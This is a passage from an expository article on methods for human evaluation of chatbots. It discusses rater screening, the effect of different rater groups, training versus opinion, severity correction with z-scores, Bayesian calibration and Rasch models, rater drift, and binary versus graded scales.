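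The main result is that the overall scores of ten real chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs, after adjusting for each worker's strictness. Correlations for the separate dimensions ranged from 0.646 for sounding robotic to 0.960 for fluency.

The agreement between the two runs' scores is impressive given that workers could talk about any topic they liked, but it is partly due to the chatbots being so different. The same six chatbots finished on top in both runs and the same four at the bottom, but the order within these groups changed, with one chatbot moving from sixth place to fourth and another from eighth to last. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.90, and when Ji and colleagues tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, the two runs gave the same answer for 82% of pairs. A developer could rely on this method to tell a good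 chatbot from a bad one, but should be more careful when comparing two that rank next to each other.

It is also hard to say how much the screening contributed. Ratings from pairs of workers who passed mostly correlated at around 0.6–0.7, while pairs who failed agreed little more than they would by chance. Some of that gap may come from the selection itself, because everyone who passed had shown that they could tell a bad chatbot from the others. Workers who answer at random favour no particular chatbot, so they pull all the averages closer together. This makes real differences harder to detect, but with a couple of hundred workers the ranking might have stayed the same even with the random answers included.

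### Students, crowd workers and developers

Screening decides which individuals take part, but researchers also choose what kind of people to recruit. The ABC-Eval team tested how much this matters in a study that they released in 2023 and published the next year (Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*). They used 400 conversations with four chatbots and compared four groups of raters:

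- 46 students who had talked to the chatbots themselves
- 8 students who only read the conversations
- 32 crowd workers from SurgeHQ who only read them
- 3 chatbot developers who only read them, and who had not worked on any of the four

Every group judged the same eight dimensions, both on a scale from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two conversations, but the smaller groups did not finish all the material.

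In both formats, the groups agreed poorly on individual conversations. Alpha between two groups rarely exceeded 0.5. For overall quality, alpha between the students who had chatted and the crowd workers was 0.23 on the graded scale and 0.16 for pairwise choices.

Developers usually care more about which chatbot is better, so Finch and colleagues also compared the gaps that each group found between chatbots, measured in standard deviations. A strict group that gives two chatbots 3.0 and 3.5 finds the same gap as a lenient group that gives them 4.0 and 4.5, provided that the two groups' scores are equally spread out. On the graded scale, the gaps found by the two student groups and the crowd workers rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. The groups differed more with pairwise choices, so the researchers recommend graded scales.

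This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every group made fewer pairwise choices than graded ratings (72 against 177 for the developers), so the pairwise results contain more random noise, which makes the groups look more different. The study also had to use a different formula for pairwise gaps, based on how often each chatbot won, so a difference of 0.2 does not mean quite the same thing in both formats.

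In both formats, the developers tended to see larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. For grammaticality on the graded scale, their average gap was 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. People who build chatbots plausibly notice more faults, but there were only three developers, so the larger gaps could also reflect personal habits. The researchers advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users think.

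In both formats, the two groups of outsiders, the reading students and the crowd workers, also resembled each other most closely on consistency. The researchers suggest that people who were not in the conversation are less swayed by their feelings about it. Finch and Choi's objection that outsiders can only guess at a user's enjoyment applies less to consistency, because anyone can find a contradiction by reading the transcript.

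### Errors or opinions?

The argument for training raters until they agree is that much disagreement comes from confusion. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently classified political texts using written rules that turned out to be vague, and alpha among the three of them was about 0.27. They rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases, classified the same texts again, and reached 0.64. They had written the new rules themselves and seen the texts before, which must have helped. But several language models, which had only the written rules, also came to agree with them much more closely, so the clearer wording evidently accounted for some of the improvement.

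The argument against training raters is that they can learn to agree on something that people in general do not agree on. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that applied detailed guidelines.

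The 20 people in the second group agreed about what the guidelines required, but they might have disagreed just as much as the first group about which posts were hateful, so their labels were not necessarily four times as good. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate. A company enforcing a content policy needs people who apply the policy, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs their opinions. Röttger and colleagues object to collecting labels without choosing between them, because the results then represent neither a consistent standard nor a survey of opinions.

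Chatbot evaluations need both approaches, often in the same questionnaire. Whether a chatbot claimed to have a dog and then denied it is a matter of fact, and a rater who misses the contradiction should be corrected. But users can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot is engaging. If it ends every reply with a question, some users would feel that it was interested in them and others would feel interrogated. If the guideline counts follow-up questions as engaging, trained raters will agree on a high score, and the results won't show that some users would be irritated.

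*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes nationally representative surveys from five countries, in which people chose between replies expressing different values, mostly to everyday requests such as travel recommendations. People's preferences varied widely within every country.

In ABC-Eval, raters who are unsure whether a reply is antisocial should "judge whether most people would find the response to be shockingly inappropriate". This instruction makes clear whose opinion counts, but it excludes minority opinions by design.

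To help find out why raters disagree, a researcher can check whether the disagreement comes from a few people or a few items. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), which studied answers that language models write from retrieved documents, traced low agreement partly to a small set of less competent workers and partly to pairs of answers that were too similar to choose between. More training might help those workers, but the right response to such similar pairs is to allow ties.

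Researchers can also ask raters to record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. A rater who cites the wrong rule has misread something, while one who cites the right rule and describes the reply correctly but still finds it dull probably has different taste. Asking the same question again a week later will expose careless answers, because they will change, but it won't distinguish a settled misunderstanding from a settled opinion, because both will produce the same answer again.

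Comparing raters with the users themselves would give the best evidence of what training does. A researcher could collect conversations in which users said whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again, then randomly assign third-party raters to receive either full training or only the question. If training removes misreadings, the trained raters should predict the users' answers better. If they agree more with each other but predict the users' answers no better, they have mainly learned the guideline. The researcher should also check the predictions separately for different kinds of users, because they could improve on average while getting worse for a minority. ABC-Eval's pilots and the hate speech experiment measured only agreement among raters, so neither can show whether training improves these predictions.

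Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to train raters strictly when they judge matters of fact, such as contradictions, and to screen them only for attention when they judge matters of taste. The broken chatbot works well for this screening because a worker can pass while disagreeing with everyone else about which of the real chatbots is fun to talk to.

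## Adjusting scores for strict and lenient raters

Raters who pass every training and screening test still differ in severity, and that alone can make the worse chatbot rank higher. In an invented example, chatbot A deserves a score of 2.5 and chatbot B deserves 2.8. Rater X scores everything 0.5 too high and rater Y 0.5 too low. Each chatbot receives ten ratings, but X rates A eight times and B twice, while Y does the reverse.

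| Chatbot | Ratings from X | Ratings from Y | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deserves 2.5) | 8 ratings of 3.0 | 2 ratings of 2.0 | 2.8 |
| B (deserves 2.8) | 2 ratings of 3.3 | 8 ratings of 2.3 | 2.5 |

A scores 0.3 higher overall, although both raters scored B higher than A. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

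### Giving every chatbot the same raters

The simplest fix is to have each rater split their conversations evenly between the chatbots. If X and Y each rate five conversations with each chatbot, their errors cancel and the averages are 2.5 and 2.8. The two raters don't have to rate the same number of conversations. If X rates seven with each chatbot and Y rates three, both averages rise by 0.2, so the gap between them is still correct.

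*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, used this design. Professional raters each scored roughly the same number of text segments from every system. The raters' average scores differed by up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German, and up to 30% for Chinese to English. But because every system had a similar mix of raters, the strict raters should have penalized all systems about equally.

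Chatbot studies easily become unbalanced when crowd workers leave halfway through, screening removes a third of the rest, or researchers add a new chatbot after the original raters have gone. The researchers then have to adjust the scores.

### Standardising each rater's scores

The most common adjustment replaces each score with a z-score, which is its distance from that rater's own average, measured in that rater's own standard deviations:

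$$z = \frac{x - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Subtracting a rater's mean makes a 3 positive if the rater averages 2 and negative if they average 4. Dividing by the rater's standard deviation also adjusts for how much of the scale each rater uses. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains why adjusting scores can matter in translation, where raters mark errors and the score is their sum. Harsh raters produce larger totals, so their scores dominate the average. The paper also considers a milder correction, which multiplies each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters have the same mean.

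Z-scores work well when every rater has seen the same mix of material. *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, compared five sources of answers and showed raters five candidate answers with each question. A rater with a low average was therefore probably strict.

In the example with X and Y, the two raters scored different mixes of the chatbots. X's ten ratings average 3.06 and Y's average 2.24. Subtracting these averages leaves A at about −0.10 and B at about +0.10, so the order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.19. X's average is low partly because X mostly rated the worse chatbot, so subtracting it removes some of the real difference between the chatbots along with the leniency. If X had rated only A and Y only B, both chatbots would score exactly 0.

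*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found this problem in a long-running translation competition. In a toy example, a rater gives four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75 out of 100, so a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. The same 50 has a z-score of +0.39 if the four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have been equally strict each time but received worse or better sentences.

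The competition had started giving raters whole documents translated by a single system, so the mix of systems varied more from rater to rater. For translation out of English in 2019, between 38% and 62% of raters, depending on the language, scored some human translations. These would tend to raise a rater's average and so lower the z-scores of the machine translations that rater scored. In Knowles's simulations, adding or removing one very good or very bad system could change how the others ranked. The rating software had also recorded some batches of work as if each came from a different person, so the "rater's mean" was sometimes the mean of one batch.

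Ji and colleagues standardised their crowd workers' ratings in this way, and chose a 0–100 scale partly to make this easier. Each worker talked to only five of the ten real chatbots. A worker who happened to get the five best would have a high average even if they weren't lenient, and standardising would remove some of those chatbots' lead. These chance differences mostly even out with well over a hundred workers in each run, but they would matter more with ten.

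Even when they work, z-scores don't measure absolute quality. A chatbot with an average of +0.5 was better than most of what its raters saw, but what they saw may have been terrible. Z-scores also give a worker who scores at random the same spread as a careful one, so workers still need to be screened.

### Estimating quality and severity together

A better method for uneven data estimates each chatbot's quality and each rater's leniency together. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018) did this for PersonaChat-style small talk in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*. They used one trained model and varied only how it chose its words. Greedy search always takes the most likely next word. Beam search develops several possible replies at once and picks the most likely finished one. Iterative beam search, which they introduced, repeats beam search while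 avoiding replies too similar to those already explored.

Crowd workers talked to a randomly assigned version for at least five or six turns and gave the conversation a score from 1 to 4. The scale had no midpoint, to keep workers from using one as a catch-all. Workers also marked which exchanges were good and which were bad. Some conversations were between two people, for comparison.

The model for the overall score has three parts:

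$$S_{ij} = M_i + B_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to version $i$. $M_i$ is how good the version is, $B_j$ is the rater's bias (positive for a lenient rater) and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Only the scores are known, and they aren't enough to determine the other values, because adding 1 to every $M$ and subtracting 1 from every $B$ would predict the same scores.

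Bayesian statistics deals with this by starting from assumptions, called priors, and revising them in light of the data. Kulikov and colleagues assumed that each rater's bias came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so raters are neutral on average. They gave every version the same priors, so none started with an advantage. Each version's typical quality $\mu_i$ was equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4, and its actual quality $M_i$ was normally distributed around $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of 1.

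To see what the prior on bias does, suppose that the versions' qualities were already known. Each of a rater's $n$ scores would then give one reading of that rater's bias, $S_{ij} - M_i$. The prior acts like one extra reading of 0, because it has the same standard deviation as the noise. The best estimate is the average of all $n + 1$ readings:

$$\hat{B}_j = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i (S_{ij} - M_i)$$

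If a rater's only score is 1 point higher than the version deserves, the estimated bias is 0.5, because the extra point could easily be noise. After five such scores, the estimate is 0.83. These estimates assume that the versions' qualities are known, which they aren't. If the biases were known instead, one could estimate the qualities in much the same way. Kulikov and colleagues used a sampling program to estimate both together by drawing many combinations of values that fit the scores and the priors.

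With enough ratings, this method would recover nearly all of the 0.3 gap between A and B in the opening example. X and Y both rated B 0.3 higher than A, and no choice of rater biases can account for this difference.

Yes-or-no labels need a different formula, because subtracting half a point from a "yes" makes no sense. The model instead gives the probability of a yes:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \text{sigmoid}(M_i + B_j + T_k), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

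The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. $T_k$ is a bias for the turn, since raters may praise some points in a conversation more than others. All three terms have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a version has $M = 0.5$, then on a neutral turn a neutral rater marks 62% of its exchanges as good, a lenient rater with $B = 1$ marks 82%, and a strict rater with $B = -1$ marks 38%. The calibrated result is $\text{sigmoid}(M_i)$, the share of exchanges that a neutral rater would mark as good on a neutral turn.

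### What the calibration changed

The study had 41 raters and 201 conversations, about 50 for each kind of partner. The table shows the scores before and after calibration.

| Partner | Overall score, raw | Overall score, calibrated | Good exchanges, raw | Good exchanges, calibrated | Bad exchanges, raw | Bad exchanges, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 2.30 ± 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 ± 0.07 |
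| Beam search | 2.67 ± 0.86 | 2.70 ± 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 ± 0.90 | 2.67 ± 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Human | 3.62 ± 0.71 | 3.37 ± 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.003 |

On the raw overall scores, the three versions are evenly spaced, with iterative beam search first. After calibration, iterative beam search is level with ordinary beam search, and greedy search's gap behind ordinary beam search grows from 0.11 to 0.40. The model evidently treated part of greedy search's raw score as an effect of lenient raters.

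The ± 0.98 on the raw score and the ± 0.24 on the calibrated score measure different things, so the drop does not show that calibration made the scores four times as precise. The raw figure is the spread of individual scores, which would stay near 0.98 even with ten thousand conversations. The calibrated figure is the uncertainty about the version's quality, and more ratings reduce it. Kulikov and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two are not comparable.

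It is fairer to compare the calibrated score's uncertainty with the standard error of the raw average, which is the spread divided by the square root of the number of conversations. For greedy search this is $0.98/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14, so the calibrated score is less certain than the raw one appears to be. This is because the simple standard error treats the 50 conversations as independent opinions, while the model accounts for the same raters appearing repeatedly and for uncertainty about how lenient they are.

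Kulikov and colleagues' conclusion that greedy search lags significantly behind is too strong for the overall score. The gap between greedy and beam search is 0.40, and the uncertainty of that gap would be nearly as large, about 0.36, if the uncertainties of the two scores were independent. The actual uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because uncertainty about how lenient the raters were as a group affects both scores equally and cancels out in the comparison.

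The results for good and bad exchanges support the same conclusion, but some of their uncertainties are implausibly small. Beam search had at least 250 exchanges, so random counting error would be about 0.03 even if all raters were identical, yet the table gives 0.01. The sampling program drew only 100 samples for these figures, which may have been too few.

It is also hard to tell whether the calibrated scores are more accurate, because the true scores are unknown. One test would be to collect a second, balanced set of ratings and see whether its raw averages are closer to the calibrated scores than to the original raw scores.

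Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, used the same approach on a larger scale, with 332 raters, 1,516 conversations and 29 versions. The best version in their main comparison planned four turns ahead and scored 1.98 ± 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.67 ± 0.16 for ordinary beam search. Each rater had fewer than five conversations on average, so each estimate of leniency is based on very little data and depends a good deal on the prior.

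### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding a fixed amount to a strict rater's scores can overcorrect the top scores, which matters for modern chatbots. Suppose a rater who is half a point too strict gives a very fluent reply a 5 out of 5. The correction raises it to 5.5, even though every rater would have given the reply a 5 and this rater's strictness had no effect on the score.

Educational testing solved this decades ago with the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use for essays and speaking tests. It predicts the odds that a rater chooses one score over the score just below it:

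$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of response $n$.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of dimension $i$. Raters may hand out high scores for fluency more readily than for engagingness.
- $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, which is how hard it is to get that score rather than the one below.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a neutral rater, the formula gives 0.8, which means a 69% chance of a 4 if the rater is choosing between a 3 and a 4. That chance falls to 45% for a strict rater with a severity of 1 and rises to 86% for a lenient one with a severity of −1. If the quality is far above every threshold, nearly every rater gives the top score and severity hardly matters.

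The thresholds also let the steps between scores differ in size. It may be easy for a response to get from 2 to 3 and hard to get from 4 to 5. Some versions of the model give each rater a separate set of thresholds, to allow for raters who avoid both ends of the scale.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that under this model, raters no longer have to agree. But each rater does have to apply their own standard consistently. A strict and a lenient rater should give the same comment different scores, and if they don't, one of them isn't rating to their usual standard.

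The model is also poorly suited to studying separate dimensions. It has a single $\theta$ for each response, so it assumes that fluency, consistency and engagingness all reflect one underlying quality. A fluent reply that contradicts itself doesn't fit that assumption. Researchers who want adjusted scores for each dimension can fit the model to one dimension at a time or use a more complex version.

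Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Although the model accounted for quality, severity, dimension and thresholds, its predictions of individual ratings were typically off by about 0.9 points. Large disagreements remained more often for coherence than for relevance. Because so much disagreement remains after adjusting for severity, researchers still need several ratings of each response.

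### A corrected ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) show in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* how much a correction can change a ranking. They reanalysed OpenAI data in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries on four dimensions from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

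Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stuck to the middle of the scale, while most raters gave a lot of 7s. T5, an older model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of any model. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

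One reason to doubt this is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, which is close to the balanced design described above. A harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, so correcting for harshness should have changed the ranking very little.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each system separately. A Rasch model has no natural zero point, so each fit sets its own. A score of 1.0 for one system may therefore not mean the same as 1.0 for another, and the new ranking may partly reflect differences between the 19 zero points. They tried a joint model that would have put all the systems on one scale, but the data could not support it. They call the work a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way of finding unusual raters, like the one who avoided the ends of the scale, than as evidence about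 which summariser was best.

### Checking that the model fits

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) sets out tests that show when a Rasch model's scores can't be trusted. The raters were nine language models answering ten questions about hateful comments, but the same tests apply to people rating chatbots. In the Rasch tradition, researchers treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the questions or the raters, and they fix those rather than the model.

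One test is whether the thresholds rise in order, so that earning a 5 instead of a 4 takes a better reply than earning a 4 instead of a 3. If they don't, raters aren't treating the scores as ordered steps, and the researcher can merge neighbouring scores. The language models' thresholds were in no sensible order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models' agreement on the violence question was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

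Another test adds a term for each combination of rater and question, to find raters who are strict on some questions and lenient on others. Of the 90 combinations, 30 differed significantly from the statistical model's predictions. All nine language models were more likely than predicted to call a comment hate speech overall, but they were generally less likely than predicted to say that it dehumanised anyone or called for violence.

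The last test identifies raters whose severity depends on what they are rating. Sachdeva and Boudol compared how nine models rated comments about 14 groups of people, and found significant shifts in severity in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine were quicker to rate a comment as hateful when it targeted Muslims. A chatbot study can run the same test by including a term for each combination of rater and chatbot. For example, a rater who hates emojis would show normal severity for most chatbots but extreme severity for one that ends every message with a smiley face.

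Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag hatefulness. Severity can evidently depend on the questionnaire as well as on the rater.

### Raters have to be linked

All these adjustments depend on comparing raters who have judged the same things. If X rates only chatbot A and Y rates only chatbot B, a low average for B could mean a bad chatbot or a strict rater, and no formula can separate the two. The Bayesian method would still produce an answer, but it would divide the low average between the two explanations according to the assumptions in its priors.

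Two raters can be compared even if they haven't rated the same chatbot. If X and Y have both rated chatbot A, and Y and Z have both rated chatbot B, then X and Z can be compared through Y. Long chains are less reliable because each link adds error, so it is safer to have all raters score a common set of responses. For the 2022 translation competition, several annotators scored the same texts from 0 to 100 for this purpose. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* used these ratings to study how annotators use the scale, and found that even small features of the rating screen affected their behaviour.

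Third-party raters can all read the same conversations, but each participant has a different one, so participants share only the chatbot. A participant who asks hard questions will get worse answers and give lower scores, which the model will treat as strictness. This isn't a problem if the questions are equally hard for all the chatbots. If they are hard for only one, the adjustment can't show how much of its low score is due to the questions and how much to the chatbot.

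For the same reason, researchers should assign conversations to raters at random. If the most experienced rater always gets the most difficult conversations, that rater's low scores will look like strictness, and adjusting for it will make those conversations seem better than they were.

### A new reviewer hides an improvement

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a real example, spread over time, of the reversal at the start of this section. They studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using nine groups of questions about issues such as response delays, interruptions and frozen video.

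One reviewer scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. A second reviewer then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third scored part of one batch. On recordings from the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewers raised this to 16.2%.

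Zara improved over these five months of engineering, but the raw scores stayed flat because the stricter reviewer arrived during the same period. The raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for the reviewers. The first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, gave a trend of 0.124, and this agreement is the best reason to believe the adjusted figure.

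The newcomer's severity varied by dimension, so a single severity figure per reviewer would not have been enough. The newcomer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first reviewer on response delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The two agreed closely on frozen video. They tended to agree on whether something had happened and to differ on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The newcomer was also more lenient about critical failures, reporting them in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for the first reviewer. Researchers should therefore estimate severity separately for each dimension where they have enough ratings, or they may spend time fixing the wrong problem.

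### When severity drifts

The standard Rasch model assumes that a rater's severity is fixed. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list this among several assumptions that real raters may violate. Some raters are more consistent than others, and some may score a subject by comparison with the previous one. For example, a dull chatbot may seem better to a rater who has just talked to an incoherent one. Mignemi and colleagues extend the model to allow for these carry-over effects and for raters who become more or less discerning over time. In chatbot studies, shuffling the order of the chatbots is an easier remedy, since carry-over then affects each of them about equally.

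Zhang and Esposito checked for drift by recalculating the gap between their two main reviewers for each batch. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would easily produce, but it did not steadily widen or narrow. The adjusted trend over five months is therefore reasonably reliable, though the adjusted score for any single batch is less so.

This check cannot distinguish a change that both reviewers share from a change in the chatbot, because overlap between raters shows only how they differ from each other. If both reviewers had become stricter by the same amount, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and the model would have attributed the lower scores to Zara.

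Shared drift does happen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can also vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

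Newcomers with higher expectations explain only part of the rise, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection. They also couldn't see the prompts themselves, only labels such as language and difficulty. Visitors may have learned to ask questions that expose more weaknesses in ways these labels don't capture. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions are unlikely to be the main cause.

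The remedy is to keep something in the study that doesn't change. For each frequently judged model, Chen and colleagues measured the monthly drift on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that rates its chatbot every month could do the same by including an old, frozen version in each round and tracking that version's scores.

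When a frozen chatbot's scores fall, researchers can't tell whether the raters have become stricter or the users' questions have become harder, because new users talk to the chatbot each time. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher can add some old conversations to each new batch without telling the raters. If a conversation scores 4.1 in March and 3.7 from the same kind of raters in August, the 0.4 drop must come from the raters, because the conversation has not changed.

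## Yes-or-no labels against graded scales

Adjusting for severity can't fully repair a scale whose points mean different things to different people. Researchers can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply contradicts an earlier one, so that raters don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4. But, as with Ann and Ben, a "yes" doesn't show how good the reply was.

### What one label throws away

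Suppose that engagingness follows a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, and that raters can score it exactly. A researcher then replaces each score with a label, which is "engaging" above the median and "not engaging" below it. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give a formula for how much this weakens the correlation between engagingness and anything else, such as whether users come back:

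$$r_{\text{label}} = r_{\text{score}} \times \frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of replies that get a yes, and $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. At the median, $p$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.399, so the multiplier is 0.399/0.5, or 0.798, which reduces a correlation of 0.40 to 0.32.

The number of ratings a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, which is 0.637, so labels need 57% more ratings than exact scores for the same precision (1/0.637 = 1.57). If two chatbots differ by 0.2 standard deviations in engagingness, a researcher needs about 390 exact scores per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With labels, the same difference becomes 54% yeses for one chatbot and 46% for the other, and the researcher needs about 615 labels per chatbot.

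The loss grows as the cut moves away from the median. If 90% of replies get a yes, the multiplier is 0.585 and the study needs nearly three times as many ratings as it would with exact scores. A label such as "fluent", which raters give to almost all modern chatbot replies, is far less informative than one that splits the replies evenly.

Real graded scales also lose information, because they round. A five-point scale with well-placed boundaries keeps about 92% of the information in an exact score, so yes-or-no labels need about 44% more ratings than such a scale to be equally informative.

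Splitting a graded scale into two categories tends to weaken correlations, but in a small study it can easily appear to strengthen them by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 observations with a true correlation of 0.30, and splitting one variable at the median raised the correlation in 24% of the samples.

### When raters read the points differently

These calculations assume that raters make no errors. Suppose instead that labels are still perfect, but one rater's 4 is another's 3, so each graded score contains an error. If $s$ is the typical size of the error, measured in standard deviations of true quality, a graded score's correlation with true quality is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. This falls to 0.798, the correlation for a perfect label, when $s$ is 0.76, so the label is better when $s$ is larger than that.

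Errors of this size are realistic, but the comparison makes yes-or-no labels look better than they are, because raters also disagree about where "yes" begins. Kulikov and colleagues' calibration model for yes-or-no labels therefore included a bias for each rater. If raters differ as much in where they draw that line as in how they read a scale, these errors affect both formats equally, and the labels still lose the detail that a scale records. Labels are better only if their question makes raters more consistent, for instance because one boundary is easier to describe than the four on a five-point scale.

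The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) uses two levels instead of five for some criteria in its scoring instructions for AI judges, because the developers couldn't describe five levels that even an expert could tell apart. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) advises against graded scales for matters such as truthfulness and recommends extracting the individual facts and checking each one.

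Adding points to a scale doesn't reliably help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several numeric ranges and found that people and AI judges agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. A graded scale can also be more reliable at one end than the other. In psychiatry, *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* simulated this for a score of how well patients respond to lithium. Splitting the score into two categories near one end of the scale detected associations better than using the full score, but splitting it at the median did not.

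Having fewer answers to choose from raises agreement by itself, so higher agreement doesn't show that yes-or-no labels are better than graded scales. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) moved from three levels to two, agreement between people and AI judges rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76 on macro F1, which averages accuracy over the possible answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad. However, if all the answers were equally common, a judge who guessed at random would also have improved, from about 0.33 to 0.50. Most of the gain could therefore come from having fewer answers, and agreement can't show whether the middle level carried useful information.

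Kappa doesn't solve this problem if researchers calculate it differently for each format. *Autorubric* (2026) used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, for graded criteria and plain kappa for yes-or-no ones. According to the paper, the average of the two isn't a reliability figure on any single scale.

### Counting several labels

Several yes-or-no labels together can distinguish a passable reply from a brilliant one, which a single label can't do. A reply that gets nine yeses out of ten is probably better than one that gets six.

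To see how much this restores, suppose that each judgement contains an error as large as the real variation in quality ($s = 1$), that the errors are independent, and that every yes-or-no question splits the replies evenly. A single label then correlates with true quality at $0.798/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.56. Any two labels correlate with each other at 1/3, so the number of yeses out of $k$ labels correlates with true quality at

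$$\frac{0.56\,k}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)/3}}$$

| Number of judgements | Yes-or-no labels, counted | Graded scores, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Three yes-or-no labels work better than one graded score but worse than three graded scores. Counting labels therefore makes sense if raters can answer yes-or-no questions faster or more accurately than graded ones.

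It also depends on the errors being independent. If a rater likes the chatbot and says yes to everything, their ten labels hold little more information than one.

### Meena's two questions

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, is an early example of combining labels. Crowd workers answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each response. They first judged whether it made sense in context, answering no if anything seemed off, whether it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to the context. As a reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

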